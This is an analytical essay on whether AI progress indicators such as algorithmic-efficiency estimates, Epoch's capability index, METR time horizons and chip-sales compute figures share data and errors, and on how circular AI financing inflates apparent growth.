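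Power figures can rarely be used to check compute estimated from benchmark scores, even though the scores don't enter the power formula. Epoch fills in the power field only when it knows the type and number of chips, and it mostly turns to scores when it lacks those details. The formula's factor of 1.82 comes from a single Nvidia server design, and Epoch applies it to every model trained on more than one chip. If the factor is wrong, all those power figures are wrong by the same proportion, but their growth rate is unaffected.

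### Two estimates of algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress is the improvement in methods and data that lets developers reach a given level of performance with less compute. Nobody can observe its overall rate directly. Whitfill and colleagues estimated it by subtraction, using the formula

a = h/ε − c

Here a is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, h that of METR's time horizon and c that of training compute, all in natural logarithms per year. The elasticity ε is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when compute rises by 1%. They estimate ε at about 0.45, using the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 model families. To estimate c, they matched the models in METR's data with Epoch's compute estimates.

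The result was a = 1.265, or about 3.5-fold a year. Whitfill and colleagues write that this closely matches an earlier estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). That paper used data on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, including their sizes, training data and perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. It found that the compute needed for a given perplexity halved every 8.4 months, a rate of 0.99, or 2.7-fold a year.

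The two estimates have some inputs in common:

| | Ho and colleagues | Whitfill and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of capability | Perplexity on standard texts | METR's time horizon |
| Models | 231, from 2012 to 2023 | Non-Chinese models in METR's data with a compute estimate |
| Source for compute | Parameters and training data, mostly from papers | Epoch's database |
| Assumption about algorithms | They multiply the value of compute | The same |
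| Researchers | Mostly at Epoch | MIT, METR and one independent, with comments from Ho |

The capability measures are quite different, which strengthens the comparison. The compute data overlap a little. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025), the database includes models that Epoch found during its research on algorithmic progress. A copy published by DataHub has columns for perplexity on the same texts that Ho and colleagues used. But most of their 231 models are too old or too small to be in METR's data, so the overlap is probably only a few well-known models such as GPT-2.

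### How much the agreement is worth

The match is much less impressive given the uncertainty in both estimates. The 95% interval of Whitfill and colleagues runs from 0.667 to 3.614, or from 1.9-fold to 37-fold a year. The interval of Ho and colleagues, 4.5 to 14.3 months, corresponds to between 1.8-fold and 6.4-fold a year. If the errors were independent and roughly normal, the two annual rates would have to differ by a factor of about five for the difference to be statistically significant, so the comparison was very unlikely to show a disagreement.

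The newer estimate also adds little precision. Under the same assumptions, the best combination of the two estimates has a standard error only 8% smaller than that of Ho and colleagues' estimate alone. If the errors are dependent, the gain is probably smaller.

If compute growth is overestimated, Whitfill and colleagues' estimate of algorithmic progress will be too low by the same factor, and vice versa. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, h is 1.19 and h/ε is about 2.62, so their estimate of 3.5-fold algorithmic progress a year implies that compute grew about 3.9-fold a year. With Epoch AI's figure of fivefold compute growth for frontier language models, algorithmic progress would be 2.7-fold a year. At the ends of Epoch's interval, fourfold and sixfold, it would be 3.4-fold and 2.3-fold. Whitfill and colleagues used all the non-Chinese models that had compute estimates and don't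 mention removing estimates based on benchmark scores. Any such estimates that were too high for newer models would have made algorithmic progress look slower.

The same kind of error could affect Ho and colleagues' figure of 8.4 months, even though they didn't use a published growth rate for compute to get it. In their statistical model, perplexity falls with more parameters, more data and the passage of time, and they treat the part due to time as algorithmic progress. If the recorded parameter counts grow too fast by δ a year, they will attribute some algorithmic improvement to parameters, and their estimate of algorithmic progress will fall by δ. The same applies to data. Since compute is proportional to parameters times data, an error in its growth again changes the estimate by the same amount in the opposite direction.

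If both datasets overstated compute growth by the same amount, the two estimates would both fall and still agree. A large shared overstatement seems unlikely, because Ho and colleagues mostly used models whose papers reported the parameters and data, whereas Whitfill and colleagues also needed figures for recent closed models.

Ho and colleagues did use compute growth for another well-known result, that physical compute contributed slightly under two-thirds of the growth in "effective compute" since 2014 and algorithms contributed the rest. They took the growth rate from a 2022 study by Epoch researchers, for which Epoch AI originally created its model database. An error in the early database would change this split but not the 8.4-month estimate.

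The shared assumption about algorithms is probably a bigger problem than the shared data. Both teams assume that a better algorithm multiplies the value of compute by the same factor at any scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested this by training models with old and new methods, and found that the gains depend heavily on scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten years of progress might yield only a 20-fold gain, compared with the 22,000-fold gain Ho and colleagues had extrapolated. Most of the improvement came from replacing the LSTM, an older architecture, with the transformer, whose advantage grows with compute.

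At the largest scales, the experiments roughly support the older estimate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that the experiments account for a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, or 2.2-fold a year. This agreement is stronger evidence than the agreement with Whitfill and colleagues, because retraining models is a different method that doesn't start from a database of published results. But only a 2.6-fold gain over the whole period was independent of scale. Developers would have missed most of the algorithmic progress if they had not increased their compute, so subtraction can't separate compute growth and algorithmic progress into independent causes.

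### Reusing the estimates

Other work already uses these rates. Tadepalli estimated how much of the growth in time horizons comes from software, as part of a study of whether AI research could accelerate itself without more compute. Combining the rate of 1.27 from Whitfill and colleagues with Epoch's figure of 4.5-fold annual growth in compute gives a software share of 1.27/(1.27 + ln 4.5), or 46%. Tadepalli compares this with two "independent decompositions", which give 52% and 40%.

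The 40% figure comes from replacing 1.27 with the 0.99 of Ho and colleagues while keeping the same 4.5-fold growth in compute. If compute had grown fivefold a year, and the subtraction by Whitfill and colleagues were corrected to match, the 46% would become 39% and the 40% would become 38%. The 52% figure comes from a capability index that Epoch researchers built from many benchmarks, and it assumes algorithmic progress of 0.30 capability units a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, checked this progress directly by comparing models with similar compute and found results from 0.1 to 1.6 units a year.

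This has little effect on Tadepalli's conclusion, because the software share accounts for only about 1% of the uncertainty in the result. The rate at which AI becomes more efficient accounts for 45%, and Tadepalli handled it more carefully. The study combines four estimates of that rate, from 0.09 to 1.17 a year, into an interval whose width is the weighted average of their separate widths, as it would be if their errors were perfectly correlated. The interval runs from 0.42 to 2.02 a year. Treating the errors as independent would have narrowed it to about 0.56 to 1.50.

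## Capability scores built from the same benchmark results

A single benchmark can track progress only for a short time, because weak models all score close to zero and strong ones close to 100%. To follow progress over several years, Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The ECI is not fully independent of individual benchmarks or of METR's time horizon, so citing them together can overstate how much they support one another.

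### How Epoch calculates the index

The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who took different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. If C equals D, the model should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score rises around that point. For example, ARC-AGI (a set of abstract puzzles) and WeirdML (a set of unusual machine learning problems) both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08. A model has to gain about 13 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, but about 35 on WeirdML.

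Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using only the scores. Models scored on several benchmarks link those benchmarks, so Epoch can compare two models that have no benchmark in common. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* described a version with around 40 benchmarks and 200 models, and Epoch AI's *Overview* puts the number of benchmarks at 41. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to qualify. The units are arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, and places every other model relative to those two.

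Epoch AI runs some of the benchmarks itself and takes other scores from official leaderboards or primary sources. A model's score can depend on who ran the benchmark. Anthropic reported that the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65% on GPQA Diamond, but Epoch got an average of 55% over 16 runs, with a standard error of 3 points. Epoch thinks the two used different settings but can't say which ones, because evaluators often don't publish their prompts.

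### Why the index cannot confirm its own benchmarks

Suppose a model has a true capability of 145. According to the formula, it should score about 49% on WeirdML and 48% on ARC-AGI. But its developer has accidentally trained it on puzzles very similar to ARC-AGI's, and it scores 72% there, which is the score expected of a model with an ECI of 150.

If the index used only these two benchmarks, and both were equally noisy, the model's ECI would come out at about 149. ARC-AGI has more influence because its steeper slope locates a model's capability more precisely. An analyst might now check the index against the benchmarks:

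| | Score expected at an ECI of 149 | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI | 69% | 72% |
| WeirdML | 58% | 49% |

The inflated score seems to fit the index well, and the accurate one looks like an outlier. With 41 benchmarks, a single bad score would have much less influence, but the check would still be partly circular. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.90 between the ECI and the benchmarks it studied, and noted that this was expected because those benchmarks are all inputs to the index. A fairer test would leave one benchmark out, recalculate the index and use it to predict the scores on that benchmark.

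Adding benchmarks doesn't reduce errors that affect many of them. Epoch's statistical model gives each benchmark its own amount of noise but has no term for an error that several benchmarks share, so anything that inflates all of an AI model's scores also raises its estimated capability. The published 90% intervals leave out this kind of error, as does an interval based on scatter.

### What a correlation of 0.73 means

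Epoch AI also measured how similarly benchmarks rank models. It calculated the rank correlation for every pair among 17 benchmarks, chosen so that each pair had at least five models in common. (Epoch's description gives the number of benchmarks as 15 in one place.) The median correlation was 0.73 across all pairs, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

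The formula for the effective number of sources requires the correlation between errors, but Epoch's 0.73 is a correlation between scores, which also reflect real differences between models. Putting 0.73 into the formula gives 17/(1 + 16 × 0.73), or 1.3, but this doesn't show that 17 benchmarks provide little more information than one.

To see how much this matters, let V be the variance of real capability among the models, σ² the error variance of each benchmark and ρ the correlation between errors. Treating the rank correlation as an ordinary one, the correlation between two sets of scores is

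r = (V + ρσ²)/(V + σ²)

Many combinations of V and ρ give r = 0.73:

| Correlation between errors (ρ) | Variance of real capability (V/σ²) | Effective number of benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 | 17 |
| 0.2 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| 0.73 | 0 | 1.3 |

Seventeen benchmarks could provide as much information as anywhere from 1.3 to 17 independent ones. The lower figure would be right only if all the models were equally capable, but the data for one of the benchmarks cover models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5.

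The correlation also depends on which models people have tested. As Epoch points out, models released years apart will rank similarly on almost any benchmark. If the errors were independent and the models' capabilities were spread half as widely, the correlation would fall from 0.73 to 0.40 without any change in the quality of the benchmarks.

The study gives some support to the idea of a single capability score, since the correlations are nearly as high across categories (0.68) as within them (0.79). The gap may exist because models have specific skills, such as mathematics, or because benchmarks in the same category have similar flaws.

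### Errors that benchmarks could share

Contamination is the best-known problem that could affect several benchmark scores at once. If a model's training data include benchmark questions or close copies, its scores will be too high, and a developer that is careless about one benchmark is probably careless about others. Epoch AI considers contamination a particular concern for MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, because developers have trained many models on similar material.

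Capability scores built from the same benchmark results can also share errors from developers' own reporting. A company that chooses the most favourable settings for one benchmark will likely do so for all of them, and anyone who copies the results will copy the advantage too. Epoch avoids this in its own evaluations by using the same documented settings for every model, but those settings can introduce other errors. Yi-34B-Chat scored 15% on GPQA Diamond, where random guessing would get 25%, because it often failed to put its answers in the required format. A model with that problem would lose points on any benchmark with a similarly strict format.

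Automatic scoring can make many models look more useful than they are. METR's *Notes* reports a study of SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software problems. In that study, about half of the recent AI-written fixes that passed the tests were not good enough for the projects' maintainers to accept.

Finally, developers may train models to do well on the kinds of task that benchmarks contain. This is probably the most important problem for forecasts, because it can grow over time. An error that is the same for every model changes the level of a trend but not its slope. But if each generation of models gets more training aimed at tests than the last, scores will rise faster than general capability on many benchmarks at once.

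### How METR measures time horizons

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score the results. To measure how long the tasks take people, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits an S-shaped curve relating the agent's success rate to the human time. The agent's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

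The current version dates from January 2026. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR has measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. It recalculated the time horizons of 14 models, and found these doubling times:

| Period | Old version | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
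| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days, with old figures for the earliest models |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

A doubling time of 196 days means 3.6-fold growth a year, while 89 days means about 17-fold. Progress on this measure has clearly been faster in recent years, but the choice of tasks strongly affects the estimates. The new version cut GPT-4's time horizon by 35% or 57%, depending on the release, and raised GPT-5's by 55%. As a result, the estimated growth rate since 2023 rose by about a quarter.

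METR also has trouble measuring the best models. In May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

### What the ECI and the time horizon share

| | ECI | METR's time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Models | About 200 in the 2025 paper | 14 at the launch of version 1.1, with more since |
| Tasks | 41 benchmarks, including mathematics, coding and reasoning | 228 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity |
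| Measure of difficulty | Estimated from models' scores | Time that people need |
| Testing software | Inspect, for Epoch's own evaluations | Inspect |
| Support | Grants and donations, with Google DeepMind funding the paper | Funders' commitments, plus model access and tokens from developers |

The most direct overlap is in the data. Epoch AI included METR's time horizons among the benchmarks in its correlation study, and described each of those benchmarks as an input to the ECI. The ECI is therefore calculated in small part from the measure that forecasters compare it with. Because the index uses 41 benchmarks, this probably explains little of the agreement between the two measures, but Epoch could easily check by recalculating the ECI without METR's results.

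Many models, including GPT-5, o3 and Claude Opus 4.5, have both an ECI and a time horizon. If a developer trained one of these models to do well on coding tests, both scores could be too high.

The shared testing software seems less of a concern. METR switched from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source program from the UK AI Security Institute. When METR ran five models on both, the time horizons changed by amounts well within the margins of error. For example, GPT-4o's fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164 minutes.

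Different people appear to produce the two measures. Epoch's researchers wrote the paper behind the ECI with members of Google DeepMind's AGI safety team, while METR's staff produce the time horizons. Their funding is only loosely connected. METR's *Updates* reports commitments of around $71 million over the six months to August 2026. METR also receives model access and tokens from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon. Support from the same company might influence what researchers study, but it wouldn't put the same wrong number into both measures.

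The strongest reason to treat METR's measure as separate evidence is that METR bases most of its difficulty estimates on how long tasks take people. Epoch infers a benchmark's difficulty from how well AI models do on it, so a mistake in Epoch's estimates would not affect METR's timings.

### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reported that growth in the best ECI score accelerated by 90% in April 2024, and called this consistent with a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon in October 2024. The match is fairly loose, since the dates are six months apart and one acceleration is more than twice the size of the other. The 40% acceleration is also not much larger than the change of about a quarter that METR got by revising its tasks.

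A later and more thorough analysis, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures and tested how well each predicted later data. The ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks all showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best fit used separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models, with progress two to three times as fast for reasoning models. The fourth measure, an index based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration.

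These four tests are not independent. WeirdML is one of the ECI's benchmarks, and much of the mathematics data comes from Epoch's own evaluations, which also supply data for the ECI. The three measures that accelerated also concentrate on programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these fields, so developers can improve models through reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards correct answers.

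Whether this training is a common cause or a shared error depends on what the measures are supposed to show. If they are meant to measure skill at well-specified coding and mathematics problems, it is a common cause, because the models did get better at those. If they are meant to measure general capability, it could be a shared error, because the models' scores may have risen faster than their ability to do other work. WeirdML is some evidence for a shared error, since it gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers have not focused on training for those conditions. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration.

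*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the more basic objection that the intervals on the ECI's scale depend on the assumptions of the statistical model. It compares the ECI to IQ, where a rise from 115 to 130 is not really the same increase in intelligence as a rise from 85 to 100. The acceleration in both the ECI and the time horizon could therefore be a "common measurement artefact rather than mutual corroboration".

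Comparisons of growth rates depend on how the scale is spaced. Epoch AI now finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for others. Stretching the lower part of the scale, or compressing the upper part, could make those rates equal without changing how the models rank. METR measures in minutes, which are a real unit, but nobody knows whether a logarithmic or a linear scale of minutes better measures progress. Going from one hour to two is the same step as going from ten to twenty on a logarithmic scale, but a tenth of that step on a linear one.

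An abrupt bend in the trend would be harder to attribute to the scale, because smoothly stretching a scale turns a straight line into a smooth curve. But Epoch found that several smooth curves fit each measure about as well as separate straight lines, so the data cannot rule out the scale as the cause of the change in trend.

Stretching the scale could change the size of the gap between two models' scores, but not which model ranks higher. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had an ECI of 142.7 (90% interval 140.9 to 143.7), compared with 135.2 (124.3 to 136.9) for Gemini 2.0 Flash, a non-reasoning model that came out the same month. Reasoning models probably were a real step forward on the kinds of problems these benchmarks contain, and results from METR's separate tasks make this more convincing. How much faster progress became, and whether it sped up for other kinds of work,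 is much less certain.

### Anthropic's version of the index

Anthropic has its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), often called the AECI. According to hugobowne's notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, it covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, combined with Epoch's public data. Few scores connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so the results are not directly comparable with Epoch's.

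The AECI was important evidence in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which METR published on November 5 after its researchers had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. They estimated that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. Zvi quotes METR's main results at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

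The two figures of about 2 should not count as separate findings, because METR based its conclusion partly on the AECI. Anthropic had also reported a 1.7-fold acceleration when it released Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026), which is not surprising because Anthropic supplied the data.

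METR had other evidence, including interviews, measures of algorithmic efficiency and staff surveys. All of it came from Anthropic, which redacted most of what METR found most informative. In informal polls, employees estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast, but according to Infobae, METR gave those answers very little weight.

METR warned that the AECI covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. It added that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look more impressive. For example, if scores now rise by 25 points a year, that is 1.9 times an earlier rate of 13 points but only 1.6 times a rate of 16. METR also thought the figure could be too low if AI takes over more research tasks and speeds up progress further.

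Outsiders can roughly check Anthropic's figures using Epoch AI's public ECI scores. Anthropic's best score rose from 126.5 for Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to 146.9 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, or 12.9 points a year. It then rose to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, or 22.4 points a year. The second rate is 1.7 times the first, close to the acceleration in Anthropic's own figures. This is useful support because outsiders can inspect Epoch's benchmarks and scores. However, Epoch's index relies on the same kind of statistical model as Anthropic's, and training aimed at tests could inflate both.

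The result also depends heavily on one model, Claude Fable 5. The acceleration is only 1.3-fold if the calculation stops at Claude Opus 4.8, released less than two weeks before Fable 5. It is 1.5-fold if the calculation continues to late July, by which time Anthropic had also released Claude Opus 5, which did not beat Fable 5's score. METR's time horizon would be a better check, since it uses different tasks and the time humans take to complete them, but it can't reliably measure the newest models because they are too capable.

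## Chip sales, capital spending and the stock of compute

Training compute describes individual models, but forecasters also want to know the whole industry's computing capacity, which limits how many models companies can train and how many people can use them. Chip companies rarely publish how many AI chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates the numbers, mostly from revenue, and converts them into H100-equivalents. Using these estimates, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) put the world's stock at about 17.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, having grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. It also noted that this growth "tracks closely" with investment, but part of that match is expected because chip revenue, the main basis for the estimates, is itself money spent on chips.

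### From revenue to chips

Nvidia's chips make up over 60% of the stock, so the Nvidia estimate matters most. Epoch AI starts with the revenue from AI computing that Nvidia reports each quarter. It splits this among chip models, mainly using what Nvidia tells investors, and divides each model's revenue by an estimated price. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains the last step, which compares each chip's peak speed in 8-bit operations with that of the H100. For one chip model in one quarter, the formula is

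C = (R/p) × s

Here C is the compute sold (in H100-equivalents), R is revenue, p is the price per chip and s is the chip's speed relative to an H100.

In the quarter to January 2025, Nvidia had $11 billion in revenue from Blackwell, the chip generation after Hopper, which includes the H100. Epoch AI assumes a Blackwell price of $33,000 to $42,000. Dividing the revenue by the geometric mean of that range, about $37,200, gives about 295,000 chips. In its work on chip ownership, Epoch AI counts 100,000 Blackwells as about 250,000 H100-equivalents, so s is about 2.5 and the quarter's Blackwell sales come to about 740,000 H100-equivalents. The estimate would be 830,000 at the lowest price and 650,000 at the highest.

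The method varies for other companies. Google buys its chips through the chip designer Broadcom, so Epoch AI estimates how much of Broadcom's revenue comes from Google and divides that by a chip price based on production costs and Broadcom's profit margin. For Amazon, it uses a chip count that Amazon disclosed. For Huawei, it combines analysts' estimates. Three of these put Huawei's 2024 output of one chip, the Ascend 910B, at 400,000 to 450,000, while the Financial Times reported 200,000. The three estimates may well be right, but it is hard to tell whether they were made independently.

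Many of these estimates draw on one research firm, SemiAnalysis. Epoch uses its figures for Nvidia's prices, Huawei's volumes, the timing of Amazon's production and the share of Amazon's chips that Anthropic uses. If SemiAnalysis's figures are consistently too high or too low, the estimates for several chip makers could be wrong in the same direction.

### Why compute tracks spending

The price per unit of performance is q = p/s, so the formula simplifies to C = R/q. In growth rates (natural logarithms per year), this becomes

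growth in compute sold = growth in revenue − growth in price per unit of performance

Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose 1.7-fold, from $115 billion in the year to January 2025 to about $200 billion a year later. Epoch AI estimates that the compute Nvidia shipped almost tripled between 2024 and 2025, so the price per H100-equivalent must have fallen by about 40%. This figure is rough because data-centre revenue includes networking equipment, but it fits the assumed prices of about $28,200 for an H100 in 2024 and about $14,900 per H100-equivalent for a Blackwell chip. On a logarithmic scale, about half of the growth in compute came from higher revenue and half from lower prices per H100-equivalent.

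The compute series depends on price estimates as well as revenue. But if the price of performance falls at a steady rate, compute sold grows at the rate of revenue growth plus a constant, so the two growth rates rise and fall by the same amount. This would hold even if every price estimate were 30% too high.

Price changes that Epoch misses are a bigger problem for trends. Suppose chips are scarce and Nvidia raises its prices by 20% while selling the same number. Revenue rises by 20%, and if Epoch keeps using the old price, its estimate of compute does too. Something like this could have happened in 2023, when there was reportedly a widespread H100 shortage and, according to Epoch, average prices were more uncertain than in later years.

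Capital spending, or capex, is what companies spend on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers. When Microsoft buys $1 billion of Nvidia chips, the purchase appears in Nvidia's revenue and in Microsoft's capital spending. Comparing the two sets of accounts is a good way to check that the sale took place, but it doesn't show how many chips were sold, because neither company publishes the price. If "compute" and "investment" both double, the two figures may reflect the same purchases, recorded once by the seller and once by the buyer.

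### Power and cost estimates from the same data

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* presents estimates of compute, power and spending that all come from one set of chip counts. The cost series multiplies the number of chips by their price. Nvidia's chip count is itself revenue divided by price, so its cost series mostly reproduces its revenue.

The power series is calculated by multiplying the number of chips by each chip's rated power. Stanford HAI reports that AI data centres had 29.6 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, which is 11.8 gigawatts for the chips multiplied by about 2.5 to cover cooling, networking and other equipment. Because this figure is calculated from chip counts rather than measured from electricity use or grid connections, it can't confirm those counts.

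A gap in shared data can make two indicators appear to agree on a sudden slowdown. In Stanford HAI's chart, the stock of compute grew by 3.9 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2025 but by only 0.5 million in the fourth, and growth in power capacity fell from 5.3 gigawatts to 2.3. This is probably because Epoch AI had Nvidia's revenue only up to October. Epoch AI has since estimated the total stock at about 20 million H100-equivalents.

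### Who owns the chips

About half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue comes from hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud and data-centre networks: Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle. Nvidia discloses their combined share but not each company's purchases. Epoch AI divides the total using estimates from Bloomberg's analysts and the research firm Omdia, then adjusts the shares using capital spending.

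For example, the analysts' figures implied that Meta accounted for about 11% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia chips would have become a smaller part of Meta's capital spending. Epoch thought this was unlikely during an AI boom, so it raised its estimate of Meta's share to about 13%. Oracle had much less analyst coverage, so Epoch's estimate of its share relies even more on capital spending. Oracle spent about $35 billion in the year to November 2025, around half as much as Meta. Epoch put Oracle's share of Nvidia's sales at 7–8%, more than half of Meta's, because Oracle says it spends most of its budget on equipment and leases its buildings.

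These adjustments are sensible, but they make the ownership estimates less useful for some purposes. Raising Meta's share from 11% to 13% increased its estimated Nvidia purchases by 18%. A chart of Meta's compute against its capital spending would then show a closer relationship, partly because Epoch had assumed the two were related.

Epoch uses different methods for two smaller owners. It estimates the number of chips owned by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, from the capacity of its data centres. For CoreWeave, a large company that rents out AI chips, it uses disclosed chip counts up to 2024 and disclosed power capacity for 2025. Converting power into chips requires knowing which models CoreWeave bought, so Epoch takes the mix from its revenue-based sales estimates.

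### Following $10 billion around a circle

In circular financing, a supplier provides the money that a customer uses to buy the supplier's products. Suppose a chip maker buys $10 billion of new shares in an AI developer, and the developer spends all of it on that company's chips. At the Blackwell price above, the money appears in four indicators:

| Indicator | What it records | Amount |
|---|---|---|
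| Private investment | The chip maker's purchase of shares | $10 billion |
| Capital spending | The developer's purchase of chips | $10 billion |
| Chip revenue | The same purchase, in the seller's accounts | $10 billion |
| Stock of compute | The chips | 670,000 H100-equivalents |

Every row is correct, but it would be a mistake to add the first three and say that $30 billion went into AI, or to treat a rise in all four indicators as four separate signs of growth, since one decision by the chip maker caused them all.

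The revenue is also weaker evidence of demand than usual. A sale normally shows that a customer, or its outside investors, thought the chips were worth the price. Here the chip maker paid out $10 billion and got it back. If its gross margin is 75%, about the same as Nvidia's, it in effect swapped chips that cost $2.5 billion to make for shares it hopes are worth $10 billion.

The compute figure could also be wrong. If the developer agreed to pay 20% more than other customers because the seller was funding the purchase, it would get only 560,000 H100-equivalents, but dividing the revenue by the usual price would still give 670,000. Renting can also cause double counting. At a data centre in Abilene, Texas, Oracle reportedly buys the chips and OpenAI uses them, so adding Oracle's compute to OpenAI's would count those chips twice.

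Nvidia's cloud service is a documented example of this kind of circular spending. According to Epoch AI, the service mostly uses chips that Nvidia has sold to other companies, reportedly including Oracle, and then rents back. Nvidia earns revenue when it sells a chip and again when a customer pays to use it through the service, and it reports both amounts as computing revenue. Epoch allows for this by assuming that only 95–99% of that revenue comes from hardware. The sums are small so far. Software and cloud services brought in about $2 billion of roughly $100 billion in revenue in 2024. Counting that $2 billion as H100 sales would have overstated the number of chips by about 71,000.

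Nvidia also invests directly in some of the smaller cloud companies that buy its chips, which is closer to the $10 billion example. Epoch AI explains that Nvidia wants to stop a few hyperscalers from dominating the market. That is a good commercial reason to invest, but the resulting sales still aren't independent of the investments.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* of 26 November 2026 warned about how companies are paying for AI. It called the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and more likely to spread stress from one area to another, according to The Business Times' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. The Bank expected hyperscalers' AI-related bond issues to more than double in 2026 to over $305 billion, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That would be about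 8% of all bonds issued by companies with good credit ratings. Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026) adds that Nvidia's backstopping of other companies in the AI supply chain has raised fears of a "Bank of Nvidia".

The Bank's warning was about financial stability, but it also matters for forecasts. Credit is a shared cause of capital spending, chip revenue and compute sales, so if lenders pulled back, forecasts extrapolated from any of the three would probably be too high.

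### What the AI Index counts as investment

The AI Index's investment totals don't come from chip makers' accounts. Stanford HAI takes them from Quid, a data company that tracks deals. The total for 2025 was $581.7 billion, up 130% on the year before:

| Type of deal | 2025 total |
|---|---|
| Private investment, such as venture capital | $344.7 billion |
| Mergers and acquisitions | $214.4 billion |
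| Minority stakes and public offerings | $22.6 billion |

The private investment figure covers AI companies that have raised over $1.5 million since 2013. A chip maker's stake in a developer could appear in that figure or among the minority stakes. Mergers and acquisitions make up more than a third of the total across the four categories, but they mostly pay a company's previous owners and may not fund any new chips. None of the four categories covers a hyperscaler's ordinary capital spending. The private figures exclude Chinese government funds, which invested an estimated $184 billion in AI companies between 2000 and 2023.

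Quid's totals are therefore reasonably separate evidence, and they haven't always moved with compute. Total investment fell by a fifth in 2023, from $253 billion to $201 billion, while Nvidia's computing revenue more than tripled. Stanford HAI describes a close match between compute and two other measures, capital spending and private funding for AI infrastructure. The accounts overlap most on capital spending.

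Stanford HAI's figures for capital spending are separate from the Quid totals, and at least one of them looks wrong. Stanford HAI says Google reported more than $150 billion for 2025, but Epoch AI gives $91–93 billion, up from $52 billion in 2024. Epoch uses this growth in one of its estimates of Google's spending on its own chips, scaling the 2024 figure of $7–7.5 billion up to $12–13 billion for 2025. Using $150 billion instead would raise that estimate to $20–22 billion, which can't be right because Broadcom earned only about $13 billion from custom AI chips for all its customers.

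### Evidence from outside the accounts

The best reply to these concerns is that people can count chips in other ways. Satellite images show data centres going up, and building permits can show how much power equipment a site will have. Companies sometimes disclose chip counts or power capacity. Analysts also estimate output from TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that makes nearly all leading AI chips. The results so far are mixed:

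| Quantity | Estimate | Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper chips sold by October 2025, excluding China | 4.3 million, from revenue | 4 million, from Nvidia | 8% too high |
| Blackwell chips sold by October 2025, excluding China | 2.54 million, from revenue | 3 million, from Nvidia | 15% too low |
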